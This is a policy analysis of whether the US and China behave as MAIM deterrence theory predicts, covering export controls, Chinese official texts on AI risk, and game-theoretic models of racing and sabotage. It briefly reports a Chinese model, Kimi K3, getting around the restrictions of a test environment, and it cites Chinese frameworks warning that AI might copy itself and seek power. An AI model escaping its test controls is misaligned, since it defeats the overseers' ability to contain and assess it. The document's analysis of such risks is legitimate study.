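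The rule's details fit an effort to manage a risk better than an attempt to stop a project. The bureau will review applications case by case, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the political background as worldwide attention to chip smuggling and an expectation that Congress would closely examine the administration's record.

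Huang had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Bessent complained publicly that the department had been slow to impose restrictions. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," Trump said, "and I understand both sides of it." If Trump was right, Lutnick put good relations with China ahead of restricting a company suspected of supplying it with computing power.

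Other parts of the government wanted to go further. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The House had already passed a bill to control remote access, and senators had proposed letting Congress review chip licenses, tracking chips after export, and compelling allies to match American restrictions. These proposals would tighten controls considerably but are still step 2.

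### The missing policy on attacks against American AI

Under MAIM, American developers may benefit from threats of sabotage, but they are also targets. A government that believed its own projects faced such threats would be expected to have a policy on what it would tolerate and how it would respond to an attack.

The United States had no specific declared policy of this kind, according to Gekker and colleagues, whose research agenda came out in July 2026. General cyber and nuclear policy would apply to a severe enough attack, but no public document sets out how Washington would respond if a foreign state stole a model's weights or sabotaged a training run. In the agenda's summary, the experts they consulted rated a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important priority of all. (A label in the body of the agenda puts it tenth.)

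They suggest a strategy in two parts. The longer part would be mostly classified and would help officials match responses to different kinds of attack. The shorter part would be public, deliberately less specific, and meant to convince adversaries that they would face penalties for an attack. The responses they mention include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. They warn that without a strategy, the United States might still respond after an incident, and so suffer the harms of escalation without having deterred the attack. They add that no office was responsible for producing such a strategy.

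Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that mutual sabotage already described the position of the AI superpowers. Sixteen months later, the United States had not publicly distinguished an attack on an AI project from any other cyberattack. The stabilizing version of MAIM that they recommended was also missing, because an agreed escalation ladder requires each government to know how the other would classify an attack on a data center. China would have to guess whether Washington would treat a ruined training run as espionage gone too far, a crime, or an act of war.

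Washington's policy on Taiwan is a weak basis for arguing that it was deliberately vague about how it would respond to AI projects. Officials have signaled for decades that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could bring an American response, while leaving unclear what they would do. They had not publicly established any such special commitment on AI projects.

### Whether secret plans could explain the mild language

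The documents in the table above do not rule out a secret American plan to disable Chinese AI data centers, because governments do not publish plans for covert sabotage. If China's accusation about its national time center is true, American agencies were secretly preparing to disrupt Chinese infrastructure while Washington publicly complained about Volt Typhoon.

That objection is strong against anyone who infers from public texts that the United States has no such plan. It is a much weaker defense of MAIM, because a plan that Beijing has never heard of cannot deter it, even if the plan might succeed as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge, meaning that each government knows the other is ready to attack, knows that the other knows this about it, and so on. They wanted this partly so that nobody would mistake a limited act of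 sabotage for the start of a war.

Common knowledge between two governments does not have to be public. An American official could have told a Chinese counterpart in private that fully autonomous AI research would bring a response. China's apparent warning in Geneva over Volt Typhoon was private, and the press took four months to find out about it. A warning about AI in the fall of 2026 might easily still be secret in December.

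The Iranian case shows why the public record is still informative. The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges was secret, but presidents of both parties said publicly for years that an Iranian nuclear weapon was unacceptable, because they needed support from Congress, allies and voters for sanctions and possibly for war. A government that found Chinese superintelligence intolerable would have similar reasons to say so, if only to explain to American companies why it would not let them sell chips. Secrecy can explain why officials did not threaten sabotage, which is step 5, but not why they stayed on steps 1 and 2 while approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips.

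A better explanation is that American officials thought they were winning. Trump gave the size of the American lead as his reason for refusing both to slow down and to cooperate, and a country that is ahead has little reason to consider sabotaging one that is behind. His language in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what Washington would do if China seemed about to take a lasting lead.

The nearest thing to a test came in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 briefly made China seem to have caught up. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry and said the country had to concentrate on competing to win. His administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and allowed them again in July.

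## How Beijing described and treated American AI

By most estimates China was behind the United States in AI throughout this period, and under MAIM the country that is behind has more reason to consider sabotage. Chinese statements about American AI therefore test the threat premise more directly than American statements about Chinese AI. They are also harder to interpret, because Chinese leaders can prepare for a conflict without explaining their reasons publicly. This makes official silence in Beijing weaker evidence against that premise than official silence in Washington.

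Beijing does announce red lines when it wants to deter someone, though. In November 2024, Xi gave President Biden four in Lima: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and China's right to development. He did not list American AI. The right to development plausibly covers American chip controls, so the closest Xi came to a red line on AI was a warning against holding back Chinese technology.

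How much a Chinese text reveals about policy depends on who wrote it. Officials repeat and elaborate on Xi's speeches, and ministers speak for the government in their own fields. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, and the *People's Daily*, its main newspaper, are authoritative, but not every article in them announces a policy. The *Global Times* is a state-backed tabloid that often takes a harsher tone than diplomats do. Scholars speak for themselves, though Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that a "world of ideas" outside the leadership, in the analyst Matt Sheehan's phrase, helps to shape policy.

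The five-step scale measures fear of a rival, so it has no step for a danger that threatens every country equally. Several of the most important Chinese texts describe that kind of danger:

| Date | Text | Standing | Main concern | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | Regulators' guidance | Future AI might compete with people for control | Shared danger |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Government policy | Unequal access to AI and weak global rules | Shared danger |
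| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Highest | AI must stay under human control | Shared danger |
| September 2026 | Article by the minister of state security | Minister | Subversion, hacking and spying with AI | 2 |
| September 2026 | *Global Times* editorial | State-backed tabloid | American efforts to hold China back | 1 |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | Party theory journal | Models escaping control, weak global rules | Shared danger |

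### What Xi and the ministries said

At the Lima meeting, Biden and Xi also agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *promising signals on ai governance from china* lists this among encouraging Chinese statements. The agreement restricts one use of AI but does not limit how capable an AI either country may build. It also required little of either government, since neither had announced plans to automate a nuclear launch. Still, it shows that the two leaders could publicly agree on a limit on AI when they wanted one.

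Official talks on AI stalled after a first round in Geneva in May 2024, although Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan's 13 points include sharing computing infrastructure, supporting open-source AI, setting common safety standards and helping developing countries, with the United Nations as the main forum. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai, he warned that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (Jiang, 2025), a Fudan University scholar's commentary in an official magazine, offers the same mixture of UN leadership,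 open source and aid as the answer to AI's risks. China's main request was for wider access to the technology, whereas a government afraid that American AI would end its independence might have asked for limits on the most powerful projects.

Xi's meetings with Trump fit the same pattern. The public accounts cited here contain no Chinese warning about American AI research. After the two met in Busan in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI as a promising area for cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Treasury Secretary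 Bessent added that people should stay involved in military decisions, and that China's own record of the meeting was short and gave little more detail.

Chinese officials took the possibility of AI escaping control seriously. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea through official documents. In September 2024, a framework issued under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator said nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. Guidelines from May 2026 ask developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior. In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

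Xi asked the July conference how people should get along with machines once they begin to think, and how a society can stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions, as quoted in a November column in the *People's Daily*. Both questions apply to Chinese machines as much as to American ones. The frameworks are guidance for developers in China, so they are evidence that Beijing worried about its own AI at least as much as anyone else's.

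### The *Qiushi* essay

The most alarming language appeared in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026. Its author uses the name Qing Yuan and gives no post or institution. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, which might even threaten human survival.

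Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Jacquesthibs cautions that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and that some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qing presents the danger as shared. The essay attributes the signs of escape to "frontier models" without saying where they were developed, and it argues that such risks cross borders too quickly for any country to manage alone. It criticizes the United States in the usual indirect way, accusing "certain countries" of obstructing cooperation by imposing repeated export controls, splitting the AI supply chain and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. It does not accuse them of building something that China must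 stop.

The remedies are mild considering the warning. Qing wants countries to draw safety red lines but doesn't name an act that would cross one. Qing also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Because agreement among rival blocs will take time, Qing suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects would be far less intrusive than inspecting data centers, and the essay contains no call to slow AI development or sabotage anyone's project.

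On November 27 the journal's website published a shorter version, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*, which keeps the warnings but omits the remedies and the complaint about export controls. Someone who read only that version could easily think Beijing had become more alarmed than the full essay suggests.

A supporter of MAIM can fairly answer that a shared danger still gives China a motive for sabotage, since China would also be harmed if an American developer lost control of its AI. But the threat premise also requires Beijing to see American projects as the likely source of the disaster. Chinese models had begun to raise the same concern, and sabotaging American data centers would not protect China from them. In August 2026, according to the Reuters report, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at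 Britain's AI Security Institute.

### American models that can hack

Beijing was more specific about a more immediate danger, hacking with AI. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model that can find previously unknown flaws in common software and develop ways to exploit them. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in July that the model had caused concern in finance and technology, but it responded by repeating the usual call for global governance and praising China's open models.

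On September 13, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the cyberspace regulator's journal as signs that hacking had entered a new phase, with serious risks to the systems that China's infrastructure depends on. His ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so he was among the officials more likely to describe American AI as a target. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

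Chen's article listed six risks, according to a Chinese financial site's summary. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to mass-produce rumors and propaganda that threaten the Party's rule. The second was hacking, and the others were spying and data leaks, foreign technology monopolies, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. On warfare, he argued that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. All six risks fit step 2. Chen did not include the possibility that one country gains a lead so large that nobody can resist it. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, similarly concludes that Beijing worried less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

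The same article contains step 1 language. In Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and quotes Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing it. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he proposed a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks. An intelligence chief is unlikely to announce a covert operation in a journal, so the lack of a threat is not very surprising. His choice of dangers is more informative, because he could have described American superintelligence as a threat to China without revealing any plan.

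### How Beijing received an offer to slow down

On September 12, 2026, the day before Chen's article, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay proposing that AI developers slow their most advanced work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed it. If Beijing had feared an American superintelligence, the proposal would have been welcome news.

The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry also objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

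Beijing had a good reason to reject Amodei's slowdown plan. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China would have had trouble welcoming that package whatever its motives. Still, a government frightened of American AI could have rejected the chip restrictions and asked the Americans to slow down anyway. The published responses concentrated on the threat to Chinese progress. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China warned about AI's risks but refused to treat them as a reason to go slower.

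### Replies to MAIM and to nuclear comparisons

No Chinese official is known to have responded publicly to the MAIM proposal, and no prominent Chinese scholar's reply seems to have reached English-speaking readers. Chinese strategists may have discussed it in Chinese or in internal papers. But "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, called for readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge between the two governments, and Beijing's public silence does little to establish that.

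The closest scholarly work, *Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Technology Analogy*, rejects the kind of comparison MAIM's name is based on. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University published it in a Chinese journal of international politics in 2025. They identify two mistakes. The first is stressing that AI and nuclear weapons are both disruptive while ignoring how differently they work. The second is treating China and the United States as a new Cold War pair, which leaves out every other country and organization. Su and Jia were not responding to MAIM, and Hendrycks and Khoja would agree that the nuclear parallel is imperfect, but the second mistake is a problem for a theory that mostly considers two states.

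Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction of countermeasures also applies to the American commission's proposal for an AI Manhattan Project. Beijing doesn't appear to have publicly threatened any in response, but this is only mild evidence against the prediction, because Washington never adopted the proposal.

Other scholars are suspicious of the whole subject. An essay from CISS argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes American companies look dangerous and indispensable, while China's preferred slogan presents AI safety as a global public good. Someone who regards warnings about superintelligence partly as marketing will need a lot of evidence before recommending an attack based on them. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong proposed in China Daily in January 2026 that rivals begin with shared technical safety standards, like those in civil aviation.

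Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, found that Chinese military experts have another reason for caution: they worry AI will make it harder for Beijing to control a military crisis or benefit from one. He studied AI in military crises rather than attacks on AI developers, and his findings may be out of date. But experts with that worry would probably not be eager to start a crisis by disabling an American data center. China's deputy ambassador to the UN expressed a similar concern in September 2026, when he urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

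None of these officials or scholars called for sabotage. Beijing could have made a threat in private, as it apparently did over Taiwan when American officials raised Volt Typhoon, but no report of a similar threat over AI had become public by early December 2026.

### Whether influential people in China expected superintelligence

Delaney suggests that China might never attack because many influential Chinese figures doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. A government that shares their doubt has no reason to risk a war over an American training run.

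In 2025, Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national political advisory body, argued that large language models were not a path to real general intelligence. His institute works on a different approach, so he had an interest in saying so. Zhu thinks general intelligence is achievable, but he doesn't expect it to come from ever larger collections of chips. This matters for MAIM because an official who agreed with him could fear superintelligence in principle and still see no point in attacking Colossus 2.

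In a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li calls AI first of all an advanced tool that people create and develop, and discusses it mainly in terms of productivity, energy and competition between companies. He also thinks the gap between American and Chinese frontier models keeps narrowing. A reader who accepts both points would see American progress as a commercial challenge that China is already meeting.

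Others in China took the prospect of much more powerful AI seriously. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called artificial general intelligence a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Jacquesthibs reports that by late 2026 Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It seems to him that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect AI to match people but mostly don't expect it to go far beyond them. If so, they were openly planning for a version of the self-improvement that the MAIM proposal treats as its main red line, without seeing it as a step toward overwhelming power.

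Some scholars went further. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, that the usual way of training models on human feedback would very likely fail to align a superintelligence. He opposed an arms race and said it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. His interviewer, Peng Fei, came closer than Zeng to blaming the United States, saying that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor. Zeng replied that countries with advanced technology had a special duty not to develop superintelligence blindly and without rules, and he recommended an effective international body to coordinate AI governance.

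By late 2026, superintelligence was no longer an obscure subject in China. In July, a group led by Yang Qingfeng at Fudan University published a report on risk and ethics in "the age of superintelligence". Li, a Tsinghua economist who once served on China's Monetary Policy Committee, and Wu urged people in *A Grand Global Collaboration* to treat AI as an emerging civilization. In September, a state news site carried a *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Together with the *Qiushi* essay, these publications make Delaney's point weaker for late 2026 than for 2025, but the change was mostly toward fear of uncontrolled AI. There was much less sign of a belief that the United States would build a superintelligence, keep control of it, and use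 it to dominate China.

Delaney puts the chance of Chinese alarm at 70%, but that alarm can lead to sabotage only if it comes before the American project is finished. If there is a 50% chance that Beijing comes to believe in an American superintelligence in time, and a 90% chance that it then expects to be disempowered, the 70% becomes 45% and Delaney's overall estimate drops from 25% to about 16%. The 50% is only a guess, but the public evidence doesn't justify assuming that Beijing would recognize the danger early.

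### What Beijing did

In October 2025 China announced its most forceful economic measure, a broad extension of its controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. Officials would review exports case by case if they were for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. The rules could have slowed the American AI industry by restricting its suppliers, so they were the nearest Chinese equivalent to American chip controls. Beijing suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce after Trump and Xi met in Busan. A government is unlikely to give up a tool it thinks it needs for survival in exchange for lower tariffs, so the episode looks much more like bargaining than an attempt to stop superintelligence.

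China also turned down computing power. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20 chip. The H200s that Beijing left in Hong Kong in late 2026 would have added about a third to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated was inside China. If Chinese leaders had thought that the next two years would decide who dominated the world, they would have had strong reason to take every chip they were offered.

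Beijing may have had sensible reasons, other than complacency, for not wanting American chips. Chips from a rival might contain hidden weaknesses, and buying them would deepen China's dependence on Washington. In 2024, China set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to reduce that dependence. But if Beijing accepted slower AI development to gain independence later, it must have expected the contest to last long enough for the investment to pay off.

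Beijing directed other public spending toward a long contest too. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan's targets are for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A national AI investment fund launched that year had about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Private companies planned to spend much more, and Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three years. But nothing in the public plans resembled a state crash program to reach superintelligence first.

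Chinese companies also kept releasing the weights of their best models for anyone to download free. Zhou lists three available by September 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. An independent testing firm ranked Kimi K3 fourth of 189 models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. One benchmark doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking overall. But Beijing allowed Z.AI to give anyone, including American intelligence agencies, a model with some of the abilities that Chen had called a serious risk to China.

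The companies released these models largely for commercial reasons, and the government gained influence as the models spread. Beijing could have stopped the releases if it believed that a small lead in AI might soon become permanent. Its tolerance of them suggests that it expected capabilities to keep spreading between countries. In that case, China had more to gain from staying close behind the leading American developers than from sabotaging them.

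## Whether a threat of sabotage would make a state hold back

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have threatened the other's AI projects, so neither has had to decide whether to give way. Reasoning, earlier conflicts and simulated crises can still suggest what a government would do. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay that introduced MAIM to general readers, expresses cautious hope that states "may be deterred from pursuing unilateral power altogether".

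A threat would produce this result only if a government believed several things at once:

1. The rival is able and willing to sabotage a bid for superintelligence.
2. The rival will leave its AI projects alone if it holds back.
3. Holding back is better than racing and risking an attack.
4. Its own companies will hold back if it tells them to.

### The cost of giving up

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, made the simplest objection in 2025. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting an AI project has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses the project either way. By this reasoning, a government might as well race and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

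Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in his essay for MIRI by distinguishing two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that an act will fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would not succeed. Deterrence by punishment persuades the opponent that it will regret the act even if it succeeds, as when a country threatens economic sanctions. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to cause escalation, but it has to make failure nearly certain. Abecassis expects sabotage only to cause delay, and a government that thinks it is competing for permanent world dominance would hardly give up over a delay. To deter it, the rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and make war more likely.

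Abecassis also suggests that the threat might work because governments are often averse to risk. They might refuse a gamble with good odds if losing meant wasting a huge investment or causing escalation. However, fear that a rival was about to win could make the same leaders more reckless. A government might also decide that interfering with its own companies was the riskier choice, since it could hurt the country's chance of winning.

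Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that a threat can target the most dangerous methods, particularly an intelligence recursion. A state could then avoid sabotage by giving up only fully autonomous research. It could continue other AI development and keep its chips, its models and most of their economic benefits. This answers the claim that complying is as bad as being attacked, as long as the rival can distinguish the forbidden research from the rest and keeps its promise to attack nothing else. The reply is less persuasive for a government that wants AI mainly for the dominance a recursion might bring, because it would have to give up most of what it wanted.

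They also point out that a state racing under threat must spend heavily to protect its data centers. They do not believe any state would, in practice, pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a firm response.

### When racing beats holding back

A simple calculation can show how much each of these arguments matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose a government gives a value of 100 to sole control of superintelligence and 60 to a continued balance with its rival. If it holds back, it gets 60. If it races and nobody stops it, it gets 100. If it races and the rival's sabotage succeeds, it returns to the balance but also suffers some extra damage, *d*, from the attack. If the chance of successful sabotage is *s*, then racing is worth

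100(1 − *s*) + (60 − *d*)*s*

This is greater than 60 whenever *s* is less than 40 ÷ (40 + *d*). If the attack destroys the project and does no other harm, *d* is zero and racing is the better choice at any chance of sabotage below 100%, which is the RAND objection expressed in numbers.

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. It assigns a value of 0 to the rival winning and −100 to the racing state losing control of its AI.

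| Assumption | Racing is better if the chance of successful sabotage is |
|---|---|
| Sabotage costs the state its project and nothing else | below 100% |
| The same, but protecting a racing project costs 10 | below 75% |
| The attack does 10 of extra damage | below 80% |
| The attack does 40 of extra damage, perhaps through a wider conflict | below 50% |
| Extra damage is 10, but a sabotaged project still has a 25% chance of winning later | below 100% |
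| Extra damage is 40, and without a successful race of its own the state faces a 50% chance that the rival wins | below 64% |
| Extra damage is 10, and an unsabotaged race has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control | below 67% |
| The same, with a 25% chance of loss of control | never better |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the cost of protection matters, since it lowers the threshold from 100% to 75%. But Abecassis's point about delay matters at least as much, because if a sabotaged project has even a one-in-four chance of recovering and winning, modest damage no longer deters the state, no matter how likely the attack is.

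The evidence from hacking and from strikes on data centers suggests that an attacker would struggle to reach an 80% chance of stopping a country's bid for AI dominance. Covert hacking would probably delay one project by weeks or months, and the other leading American companies could keep working. On these numbers, a threat of sabotage would not restrain the US government unless it came with a serious risk of wider conflict.

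The result reverses if an unsabotaged race has more than a 20% chance of ending in loss of control, because holding back is then better even without a threat of sabotage. A government that accepted the MAIM proposal's warnings about uncontrolled AI would therefore need little or no pressure from a rival to hold back, but one that dismissed them, as Trump did in 2026, would be much harder to deter.

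Formal models of the race reach different conclusions for similar reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause. It describes a dispute over whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, in which each would rather pause if it is confident that the other will too. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma because a race raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that incentives favor acceleration until states have ways to coordinate. By contrast, Martin and Kelly's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice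 for each state. As the table shows, a moderate change in the estimated danger of losing control is enough to turn one answer into the other.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the choices open to the United States and China. In the first model, each country makes a single decision. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when each side makes its own best choice, they sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated interactions and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition less stable. In other games, repetition often helps cooperation because players can reward it later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

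Root's first model supports MAIM's forecast that rivals will sabotage each other, but it counts against the premise that the threat of sabotage would make a state hold back. A threat deters a state only if the state believes it won't be attacked if it complies. If a rival's best choice is sabotage whatever the state does, holding back does not make the state safer.

### Whether fear would stop the saboteur

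Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility is the saboteur's fear of escalation. If a cyberattack or missile strike on an American data center might lead to nuclear war, China's leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence. The United States could encourage that choice by committing to massive retaliation, protecting its AI projects, and concealing their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a MAIM arrangement without agreed red lines. They add that an American president who slowed down under a Chinese threat might appear to be giving in to blackmail.

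Mazarr returned to the subject in February 2026, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to threatening a country's whole AI industry, but a weaker one to the limited first steps that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, in which a saboteur might damage one project and wait to see whether its owner backs down. Mazarr also notes that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack might be able to prevent it, so the threat gives a leading state that is already moving fast a reason to go even faster.

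A saboteur that only wants to stop a project still has to fear the victim's response, so Hendrycks and Khoja's distinction between disruption and retaliation doesn't solve this problem. Their argument about legitimacy comes closer. They say a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage proportionate self-defense. If both governments accepted this view, the victim might respond more mildly. But a government that had authorized such a bid would be unlikely to accept that its rival was acting in self-defense.

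Beijing might accept a greater risk of war to sabotage a US AI project as the project gets closer to success. Suppose it counts domination by the United States as a loss of 60 points and a major war as a loss of 300. Early in a race, it sees a 50% chance of domination, which sabotage would cut to 20%. Sabotage then reduces its expected loss from domination by 18 points (0.3 × 60), so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of war by less than 6 percentage points (18 ÷ 300). If the chance of domination without sabotage later rises to 90%, and sabotage would still cut it to 20%, the reduction is 42 points, and Beijing should accept an increase of up to 14 percentage points in the chance of war.

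A quiet cyberattack might meet the 6% limit, but a missile strike on American soil probably would not meet even the 14% limit. The threat also becomes more believable as superintelligence approaches, but that is when the leader has the most to gain by continuing and the rival has the least time to act.

### What AI developers and governments did

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have slowed, limited or opened up a frontier AI project because it feared sabotage. Spending and ambitions grew instead. In January 2025, two months before the MAIM proposal, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together made capital investments of nearly $300 billion in 2025, much of it for AI, and early in 2026 they told investors to expect about $500 billion that year.

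Companies also became more open about wanting superintelligence. In June 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang to lead it, three months after he had co-written the paper warning that a bid for superintelligence would provoke sabotage. His move may have been consistent with the paper, which also argued for American competitiveness and objected to a state seeking a monopoly, not to every company working on advanced AI. But it shows that the warning did little to slow even people who took it seriously. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). OpenAI was equally public about its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

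China spent less, but its companies did not cut back either. In September 2025, Alibaba said it would add to the 380 billion yuan it had already promised for AI and cloud computing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, that restraint fits MAIM's prediction, but reasons unrelated to American sabotage explain it better. Chinese companies had fewer advanced chips, many influential people doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence, and the government cared more about spreading AI through the economy.

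Some developers slowed down or limited particular work. OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments in August 2026, and Amodei called for a slower pace the next month. Their stated concerns were dangerous capabilities and AI safety, not an attack by a foreign state. The UAE came closest to responding to an attack when it began redesigning its planned AI campus after Iran's strikes, but it did not stop building the campus.

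This is strong evidence that the threat was not already holding back the leading projects in 2025. It is much weaker evidence of how a government would respond to a specific, private ultimatum, because no such ultimatum is known. The possibility of sabotage may still have slowed the growth in spending slightly, though nobody has pointed to a decision that it changed.

Even if the American government wanted to comply, private companies run the projects, so it would need legal authority to stop several competitors at once and a way to check that they had stopped. China's Communist Party has more direct influence over companies, but it would have to prove its compliance to a distrustful rival.

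### The precedent of Iran's nuclear program

Hendrycks and Khoja consider Iran's nuclear program a better analogue than the Cold War, and it provides more than twenty years of evidence on how a state responds to threats and sabotage.

The first evidence, from Iran's nuclear program, favors MAIM. In 2002 an exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, and in 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had also stopped designing a weapon in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after the discovery. The United States had invaded neighboring Iraq earlier in 2003, so fear of attack may have contributed. Iran resumed enriching uranium in 2006.

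Iran then faced covert sabotage, including Stuxnet and the killing of several nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. It replaced its damaged centrifuges and expanded the total from roughly 9,000 around the time of Stuxnet to about 19,000 by the end of 2013.

A precise red line seems to have worked better. In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough 20% enriched uranium for one weapon. Over the following year, Iran converted some of this uranium into a less threatening form and kept its stockpile below the line. It also installed more centrifuges, which would let it cross the line more quickly later. Iran therefore held back on the activity Israel had named while advancing on others, as Wildeford and Delaney's salami-slicing argument would predict for AI.

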